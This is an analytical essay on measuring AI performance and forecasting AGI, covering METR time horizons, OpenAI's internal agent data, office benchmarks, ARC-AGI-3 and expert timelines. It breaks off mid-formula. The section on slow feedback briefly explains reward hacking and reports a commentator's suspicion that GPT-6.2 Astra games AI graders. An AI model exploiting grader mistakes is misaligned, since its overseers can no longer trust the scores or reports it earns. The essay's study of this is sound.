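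By early 2026 METR was also running out of hard tasks. Its January suite had 228 tasks, but METR counted only 31 that took eight hours or more, and none took longer than 30 hours. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that plausible time horizons for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable.

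### Harder tasks, and tasks without an answer key

METR responded to this shortage with the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, which added much longer tasks with checkable answers. These tasks produced the figure of up to 27 hours. The update also compared models directly with skilled people on coding and on optimisation, where the aim is to make a program run faster or a model train better. The models usually matched or beat the people METR tested. This comparison avoids some of the problems with horizons because it does not require converting difficulty into hours.

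Models did worse when the work called for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newer models are improving at evaluation design, though. METR placed recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. A design can evidently meet a minimum standard without being useful to researchers.

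Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tests, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. Researchers have to read and score each answer, which is slow, and they may disagree about its quality.

In July, METR introduced an "expenditure horizon" to compare people and AI agents by cost. It is the budget below which an agent achieves more than a person for the same money, and above which it achieves less. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, which used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, mostly on ideas that failed. Six AI models were then given up to $10,000 per run. The best two improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%, and the estimated horizons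 ranged from $0 to $3,300. Stronger models have since come out, and the trial covered only one contest, in which people had already found the easy gains.

### What happens inside OpenAI

OpenAI's data come from tasks that its researchers gave to agents as part of their work. The company estimates that between March and October, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Nobody timed a person doing these tasks. The company's September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), describes the method it used at the time. An AI classifier examined the agents' work, estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain.

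Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one and 25% of those to write code for inference (running a finished model for its users). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds rates for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The low rate for inference code stands out because agents do best at programming on METR's tests. Evidently, knowing that a task involves writing software is not enough to predict whether an agent will succeed at it.

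Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. The success rate rises if researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more of those tasks, but falls if they become more ambitious and delegate harder ones. The data also leave out tasks that nobody thought worth delegating.

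The agents are valuable even at these rates. In an internal survey that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's newest internal model to having help from a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. An agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of labour if its failures are easy to spot. However, TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct.

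In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, because the definition allows for human direction and does not specify a success rate. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention by a researcher. None of these figures measures how much faster research as a whole is moving, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines.

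### The standard of a good employee

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested six models on tasks from its staff's work, such as research and the analysis of data centres. People graded the results against the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of the six models fully met the standard on any task. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor would at analysing a data centre.

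A system can average 82% and still produce no acceptable results, because a report has to be right as a whole. A report that collects the correct figures but misses the main finding may earn most of the marks and still need a colleague to redo it. Hong found failures of this kind on research tasks, where models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble picking out what mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that asking a model to check its own report would not have fixed these faults.

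The two models are 17 points apart in this study but score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the index would not have helped a manager choose between them. The study covers only one small organisation, which has demanding standards and staff who know AI research unusually well. An employer that needed only contractor-level work would have found some of the models' work already good enough.

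Other recent tests cover office work more broadly, and the best models get roughly half to three quarters of it right:

| Test | What the model does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Completes business workflows | Gemini 4 Carbon 53.9%, Claude Fable 5.2 51.4%, GPT-6 Astra 41.4% |
| AA-AnalystAgent | Answers questions from real spreadsheets and reports | GPT-6.2 Astra 62.5%, counting only questions it got right on all five attempts |
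| OSWorld 2.0 | Operates ordinary computer programs | GPT-6 Astra 72.6%, at about 40 minutes per task |

The first row comes from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the second from IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), and the third from OpenAI. None of these percentages means the same as METR's 50%, because none is based on measurements of how long people take to do the tasks.

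The spreadsheet test has the most useful design for an employer, because the model must get the same question right five times. In one task, the model uses expenditure reports from California's public health insurance programme to work out what the programme spent on medical transport. If every question were equally hard, a score of 62.5% on all five attempts would imply a success rate of about 91% on any one attempt, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.625. Questions differ in difficulty, so the true single-attempt rate is between those two figures. A test that allowed only one attempt could therefore make the same model look much more dependable.

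The choice of jobs also affects which model ranks first. The research firm SemiAnalysis built the GDPx test from 206 professional tasks in eleven fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. In Kan, Megalaa and colleagues' *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. SemiAnalysis picked fields where it expects the most advanced models to be worth their price and left out others, such as government and real estate, so a high GDPx score is weak evidence about most office jobs.

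### Hours or minutes?

Naam thinks figures from inside AI companies show that METR's horizons are badly misleading about real work. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which published similar data with one of its Gemini 4 models. He finds that the 80% horizons current models should have on METR's scale are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. He does not accuse METR of carelessness, because he thinks a test with automatic scoring inevitably favours clear-cut tasks, while real work is messy.

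OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check of Naam's number. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour ranges are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. Putting OpenAI's rates of 46% and 35% at those points into METR's formula gives a k of about 0.66, a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The estimate is crude because it uses only two data points, and the 80% figure requires extrapolating far below two hours. It still suggests that Naam's number is about the right size, but it also shows that his choice of 80% makes the gap look larger. At 50%, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's 2.2.

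One reply is that the two sets of times assume workers of different speeds. METR's contractors start each task without knowing the project, so METR advises reading "two hours" as the time a new hire or freelancer would need. Someone who already knew the project would be faster. Naam accepts this and puts the difference at up to tenfold. Dividing METR's times by ten would remove nearly all of the gap at 50%, but would still leave them three to four times too long at 80%. However, ten is the upper limit, and OpenAI's times are a classifier's estimates, which may not reflect an expert's speed either. If experts were typically three times faster, METR's figures would still be about 4 times longer at 50% and 11 times longer at 80%.

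Ambiguity is another possible explanation. Lee points out that tasks at work, unlike benchmark tasks, are often not well defined. A researcher may ask for something impossible, leave out a crucial detail or change the plan halfway through, and a capable person might fail at the same request. Such failures reduce the 80% horizon by a much larger proportion than the 50% one. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and a k of 1, so that its 80% horizon is one hour. If 15% of requests, whatever their length, are bound to fail, the 50% horizon falls to 2.8 hours and the 80% horizon to 15 minutes, even though the agent is as able as before.

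Naam says he has already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools, and that his conclusions hold despite the uncertainty. The ambiguity also supports his case in one respect, because finding out what a colleague really wants is part of most jobs. If an agent fails on an unclear request that an employee would have asked about, the failure counts against the agent.

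The other side of his comparison is weaker, because the long horizons are converted from scores on Epoch's index using a rule of thumb that about five points double METR's 80% horizon. The highest 80% horizon he takes directly from METR's chart is 4 hours, for Mythos Preview, an older model. That is about 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. He argues persuasively against reading METR's hours as hours of ordinary employment, and METR gives the same warning. His exact multiples deserve less confidence, because they combine a figure that is very sensitive to stray failures with one that was estimated, not measured.

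### The upper end of the profile

In mathematics, the same generation of systems has done what no person had managed. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem, which had been open for roughly nine decades, as The Tribune reported in *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort*. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow, and the problem is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or whether its speed can become infinite at some point. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

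A time horizon cannot describe these results, because METR sets a task's length by how long people take to complete it, and no person had solved Navier–Stokes. Any number of hours assigned to it would be arbitrary. Adding such tasks to the suite would raise the fitted curve without showing how well models do tasks of the same supposed length in other fields. At the company whose model solved Navier–Stokes, agents still produced working inference code in only a quarter of attempts.

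Scores differ by field even among tasks that computers can check. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, split Epoch's index by subject and found that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. According to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. Math problems rarely test that second ability because they specify exactly what counts as an answer.

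Failed attempts also matter less in mathematics than in most jobs, because one correct proof is enough. A model that finds a proof in 1% of independent attempts has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one in 500 tries, and a reliable proof checker can discard the rest. By contrast, an agent that updates 500 customer records and gets each one right 99% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting them all right.

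## Which abilities are missing, and can present methods supply them?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has identified eight limitations that separate current systems from AI able to automate most cognitive labour. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* bases them on expert interviews, a literature review and a workshop with AISI researchers. AISI mostly interviewed people who expect further scaling of language models to be enough for AGI, because it wanted to study barriers to AGI in the near future. Researchers who think this approach is mistaken would probably have named different obstacles.

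Two of AISI's findings are out of date. It cites METR's older estimate that the length of tasks models can complete doubles about every seven months, which implied that models would complete month-long software tasks by 2030. METR's November 2026 estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months. Most of AISI's experts also considered the lack of original scientific insight a major shortcoming, but AI has since helped to solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics. AISI's concerns about judgement, learning on the job and reliability have held up better.

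### Judgement when feedback is slow

Some decisions are hard to assess even long after someone has made them. A company's strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and luck and competitors affect the result as well. Reinforcement learning works poorly on such decisions because it needs a large number of trustworthy scores. In a simple version, the model makes n attempts at a problem and the training program compares each attempt's score, rᵢ, with the average:

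advantage of attempt i = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n

Suppose a model writes a program eight times and two versions pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25. An attempt's advantage is its score minus this average, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. The training program makes the steps in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The tests take seconds, so a developer can repeat the process millions of times, which is why models improve fastest at checkable tasks.

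To grade a business strategy, the developer can ask a person or another model for an immediate opinion instead of waiting for the outcome, but opinions are less accurate. If a grader judges an answer correctly with probability q and errs at random, the number of gradings needed to tell a good answer from a bad one is roughly proportional to q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)². A grader that is right 60% of the time therefore needs about 40 times as many gradings as one that is right 90% of the time. Consistent mistakes are worse, because a model can learn to exploit them, which is known as reward hacking. Mowshowitz suspects GPT-6.2 Astra of reward hacking and finds it very good at pleasing an AI grader. This is a commentator's impression, but it fits METR's finding that its researchers had no use for the evaluations that models designed.

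AISI suggests that officially winning contests that no program can grade, such as some essay prizes, would be a sign of progress. A long track record would be stronger evidence. For example, an agent could make several hundred dated business recommendations, and testers could later compare them with those of experienced people who had the same information.

### Memory that lasts

People get better at a job by doing it, but a model's weights stay fixed after release. Some of AISI's interviewees thought AGI would be impossible without continual learning, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories on the ten-domain test. Developers usually work around this by keeping earlier work in the model's context, the text it can take in at once. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), whose co-author Adam Khoja also helped write the test, calls this a "capability contortion" that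 is impractical over weeks or months.

An alternative is to keep training the model on its experience. However, the same weights hold many pieces of knowledge, so storing a new one can damage others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) measured this by training a small Qwen3 model on twenty invented facts, one after another, then testing it on the first nineteen. Some questions required reasoning. For example, one fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C, and a question asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

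The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when training repeated each fact in two fixed formats, and 46% when training used 24 varied examples per fact, including paraphrases and practical consequences. In a follow-up experiment, whether an old fact survived depended on how the researchers trained the later facts, and hardly at all on how they had trained the old one. Some of the loss was a failure to access facts that the model still partly stored. Even when it failed every question about a fact, it typically kept about 69% of the extra probability that training had given to the original statement. The main experiments used a model with about four billion weights, with its reasoning mode switched off, so a frontier model might do better.

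Large updates seem to cause much less forgetting. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports that five of six models trained further on newer web text also improved on questions about the period before their original cutoff. Newer pages overlap with older ones, so the training probably refreshed old knowledge as it added new. Developers can therefore keep a model's general knowledge current. Learning a particular job is harder, because it depends on a few experiences that appear nowhere on the web.

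Agents that rely on notes and context have their own problems. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested whether frontier models improve with experience, using a measure that separates learning from prior ability. The agents often read too much into what they had just seen or failed to reuse what they had learned. Purpose-built memory systems did worse than leaving the earlier work in context. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), agents that kept their experience explored less, but sometimes skipped checks that the new task needed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) concludes that software outside the model is enough for some kinds of change, but others require updating its weights. Reinforcement learning during use adapted best when facts changed, but noisy rewards easily disrupted it, so continual learning partly depends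 on solving the feedback problem.

A fair test of continual learning would give an agent six months in a job, then compare it with a fresh copy of the same model that could read all the agent's files. If the experienced agent did clearly better without losing older skills, continual learning would be largely solved. AISI suggests watching for methods that let models adapt their own weights, especially once those methods move from demonstrations into real use.

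### Reliability over many steps

If every step of a job succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, a job of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 100-step job succeeds about 37% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. This assumes that a single error ruins the job. If the agent makes errors at a rate e and notices and repairs a share c of them, the formula becomes:

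chance of success = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

The table shows the results for an error rate of 1% per step.

| Share of errors repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that repairs 90% of its errors can do jobs ten times as long with the same chance of success. Errors also tend to cluster, so a calculation that treats them as independent underestimates the chance of success. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on nine projects out of ten and gets 10% of the steps wrong on the tenth. Its average error rate is 1%, but it completes about 90% of its 100-step projects.

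Self-correction only works if the model can detect its mistakes. AISI notes that models are often confidently wrong, possibly because training rewards confident claims. If a grader gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. If the grader also deducts w points for a wrong answer, a guess raises the expected score only when its chance of being right exceeds w/(1 + w), which is 75% for a three-point deduction. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, and that Anthropic's models of the time did so much less often. They conclude that ordinary engineering can fix most of the problem.

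Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes a test of consistency on easy questions, released on 24 November 2026. A model has to answer 544 elementary prompts, and slight variations of them, correctly every time. In one prompt, the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. Google reports significant progress by frontier models over six months, but is still collecting everyday questions that they get wrong.

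Even a perfect score would leave doubt about long jobs. If the prompts were a random sample of easy tasks, 544 correct answers would show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate was below about 0.6%. An agent needs an error rate of about 0.001% per step to finish 1,000-step jobs without a mistake 99% of the time. Testers would need roughly 300,000 error-free trials to establish that rate directly.

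### Learning an unfamiliar task

The ARC-AGI tests measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Their creator, François Chollet, co-founded ARC Prize, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. The games in ARC-AGI-3 avoid language and outside knowledge, and rely only on basic concepts such as objects (Chollet, 2026). The test therefore measures exploring, inferring rules and planning separately from what a model has memorised.

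Language models learn from enormous numbers of examples, so they may treat an unfamiliar game like a familiar one. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for *Breakout*. Models also identified what individual moves did but not how the game worked as a whole.

Scores have risen very quickly since then. The table draws on ARC Prize; The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*; and, for December, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

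| Result published in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Set-up that preserves reasoning between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

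The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. For each level, it is the median number of moves among those who completed the level, so it leaves out people who gave up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used about 52% fewer moves per level than this baseline in the set-up that preserves reasoning. Astra invented a compact notation for each game's objects and rules. In a separate trial that allowed it to run code, it wrote a maze solver and a program to predict how guards moved.

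*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the near-perfect score to OpenAI's software around the model. Chollet considers such software fair if it is general-purpose and open to all customers, and if testers report it clearly. Training on similar games is a more serious concern, because developers of recent models knew the format of ARC-AGI-3 in advance. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Claude Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 recognised common rules before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in less familiar ways. The creator of Witness thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't confirm it.

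Scores on a new kind of test are therefore most informative on release day, before developers can prepare for it. Every frontier model scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March, and Astra reached 99.9% a little over five months later. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Little of this gap would remain if models did about as well as people on the first day, on both untidy tasks and closed games.

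### Original ideas

AISI found that agents built to write scientific papers mostly recycled existing ideas or pursued uninteresting hypotheses. This was not surprising, since language models learn from what people have already written. But mathematical work in 2026 shows that they can go further. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Port reports in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* that Alpöge came up with the initial strategy and the AI later contributed several surprising steps that were crucial to the proof. About 10,000 OpenAI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, and the mathematicians who coordinated them did not act as subject experts.

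These successes are clearly original, but people had chosen the problems long before. Software can check a proof, but nobody has a comparable check for whether a research question is worth asking. Epoch AI's staff found that models reused existing ideas when given the group's research to do.

AISI suggests tracking how many AI-generated hypotheses later prove correct and whether leading journals accept papers by AI. The hardest part of this gap would close if models regularly proposed questions or concepts that specialists then used in their own work. That could take years to establish, but ARC-AGI-4 may give earlier evidence because ARC Prize is designing it around tasks that require new ideas.

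### Action in the physical world

AISI's report covers only cognitive labour, but some definitions of AGI include physical work. Physical skill is harder to train because recordings of robots at work are scarce compared with text, and each attempt with a real robot takes time and may break something. Developers can run many more attempts in a simulator, but simulated objects don't behave exactly like real ones.

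Understanding what happens in a scene is part of the difficulty. Khoja and Hiscott describe IntPhys 2, a test from Meta in which a model watches videos and judges whether the events are physically plausible. The best models of 2025 did only slightly better than chance. Models also did 15 to 40 points better on a visual IQ test when given the problems as text instead of images, which suggests they could reason about the problems but had trouble seeing them. These results are more than a year old, and judging a video is much easier than acting. Better evidence would come from a robot that could enter an unfamiliar home and cook a meal or fix a tap about as dependably as a person, without engineers preparing it for that home.

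### Is more of the same enough?

Khoja and Hiscott think present methods can supply nearly every ability on their list. They expect ordinary engineering to fix the weaknesses in vision, hearing, speed and accuracy. They think continual learning needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024, but smaller than the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They point to rapidly rising scores. On one test of spatial reasoning, OpenAI's models went from 43.8% in May 2024 to 70.8% in August 2025, while people average 88.9%. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have since risen more dramatically. But their list comes from a test of mental abilities that has no category for judgement under slow feedback or for original research, so a system could get a full score and still lack two of the abilities that are hardest to supply.

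Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who long led AI research at Meta, argues that understanding the physical world will take more fundamental advances. Most details of a video, such as how each leaf moves, are unpredictable and unimportant. He therefore wants systems to predict an abstract description of what happens next and use those predictions to plan. Gary Marcus favours combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In its review of that year's contest, ARC Prize (2025) also wrote that AGI required new ideas.

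Some small-scale evidence supports Marcus's approach. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program they built without any neural network, which solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a few thousandths of a cent each. Combined with a leading neural system from 2025, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, far below the 2026 winner's 91.25%. Astra's methods fit both views. It solved games by writing down symbols and rules, as Marcus might have hoped, but nobody had to build a separate symbolic system into it.

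The case for scaling would be stronger if models scored highly on the first day of ARC-AGI-4, if a version of an existing model learned a job over several months, or if progress on real work kept pace with benchmarks. Naam reports that progress on real work has not kept pace. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend implied. But the period is short, and researchers may have given the agents different kinds of work during it.

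The case for new architectures would be stronger if several generations of larger models made little progress on memory or intuitive physics, or if a different design matched current models with far less data and computing power. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. That is impressive for its size, but the benchmark covers a single kind of puzzle, and a rival to language models would have to be as efficient across many kinds of work.

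## When might the gap close?

In spring 2026, a panel of AI experts gave 2050 as its median date for AGI, assuming AGI arrives this century. In November, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, estimated a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. These milestones are similar, so the forecasters mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve. The nearer dates depend on AI speeding up AI research, and doing so more as models improve.

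### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the industry and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of its April and May survey. Under the survey's definition, an AGI must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. This definition is strict, because a system that falls short in even one of these occupations doesn't qualify.

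The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

The dates leave out the one-in-five chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Multiplying the experts' probabilities by 0.8 to account for it gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s.

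The panel seems to have been too cautious when it forecast the longest METR time horizon, at 80% success, that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR has since measured 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, which would mean 80% horizons of roughly five to seven hours if success falls with task length as it did for Mythos Preview. However, METR has changed its tasks since the survey. Even if the panel underestimated progress in software, that doesn't show that 2050 is too late, because its definition depends on the occupation that is hardest for AI.

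### Criticism of the panel's questions

The main public criticism is about a question in the panel's first survey, in 2025, which offered three scenarios for AI in 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that even the "slow progress" scenario was ambitious. In that scenario, AI could do about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots could make coffee in some homes. No scenario described stagnation, so the choices may have pushed respondents towards expecting fast progress.

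The post also points out that the Institute misreported the answers. The question asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, but the Institute presented the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as its probability. These are different quantities, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

One of the survey's authors, replying in a personal capacity, defended the design. Respondents had to pick the "best matching" scenario, the author said, so the slow one also covered slower outcomes, and other questions covered a wider range. The Institute did change its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

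The 2026 question about AGI avoids that mistake by asking directly for the probability that a majority will agree, but its wording could still matter a great deal. The post cites a survey by another group, AI Impacts, in which the median date for AGI moved by 69 years when the question said "occupations" instead of "tasks". The survey author replied that people can reasonably disagree about whether the two wordings mean the same thing.

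### A forecast that keeps moving

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research in 2027. The group has since published several forecasts, using three milestones:

- An automated coder is good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would rather use AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI.
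- "Top-expert-dominating" AI is better than the best human experts at virtually every task, and could do all white-collar work.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Fully autonomous coding | 2027 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Fully autonomous coding | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
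| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 (all the forecasters) |

The first two rows come from HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), and the third from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). The last two rows and the 35–65% range for top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

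The biggest reason for the November change was METR's study of Anthropic, from which the group calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. The forecasters then kept only the model runs that matched the new figure, and the median date for a superhuman AI researcher became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

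The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several rely on METR's study or on Anthropic's internal figures. If those figures exaggerate the speed-up, the methods will tend to be wrong together. The group says its analysis of why its model failed is highly preliminary. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

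### What the heads of laboratories expect

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, said in January that AGI was five to ten years away. By early June he was saying 2030, give or take a year, and in October he said two to three years. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports that by AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has also proposed a demanding test, in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

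In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), Gary Marcus accepts Hassabis's definition but sides with the January forecast and predicts that AGI will not arrive this decade. He quotes Hassabis as saying in January that existing systems were "nowhere near" the highest levels of human creativity, and that robots were still far behind athletes.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all people at almost all tasks within two to three years, which means by January 2028 at the latest. His co-founder Jack Clark gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its successor without human involvement. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) argues that AI can already do the engineering needed to build today's systems. He is less certain that models will have the creative ideas needed to advance research,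 which he thinks depends on scaling trends continuing.

Sam Altman has set OpenAI an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he said the company might completely fail. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI now describes its progress towards this goal as strong.

| Forecaster | What must exist | Date | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2050 (median, if before 2100) | A majority of the panel |
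| AI Futures Project | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No agreed test |
| Amodei | AI better than almost everyone at almost all tasks | By January 2028 | No agreed test |
| Altman | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a goal) | OpenAI's judgement |
| Clark | AI able to build its successor unaided | 60% by the end of 2028 | A successor built without human work |
| Hassabis | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | Partly, his Einstein test |
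| Marcus | The same as Hassabis | Not before 2030 | The same as Hassabis |

The laboratory leaders know about unreleased models, but they also have reasons to favour early dates. The prospect of imminent AGI helps a company attract investors and researchers, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. Hassabis is chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and chairs Google DeepMind. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously.

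Few of their forecasts have reached their deadlines. Elon Musk predicted AGI in 2026, according to StartupCafe's *Director general Google DeepMind* from March 2025, and that prediction has less than a month left. No current system is known to meet the panel's definition, though a supporter of Musk's prediction could argue that GPT-6 Astra fulfills it.

### Extending the horizon trend

A trend in measured results relies less on the opinions of people with a stake in the answer. If a model's time horizon is now H₀ and doubles every d months, the time until it reaches H is:

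months = d × log₂(H/H₀)

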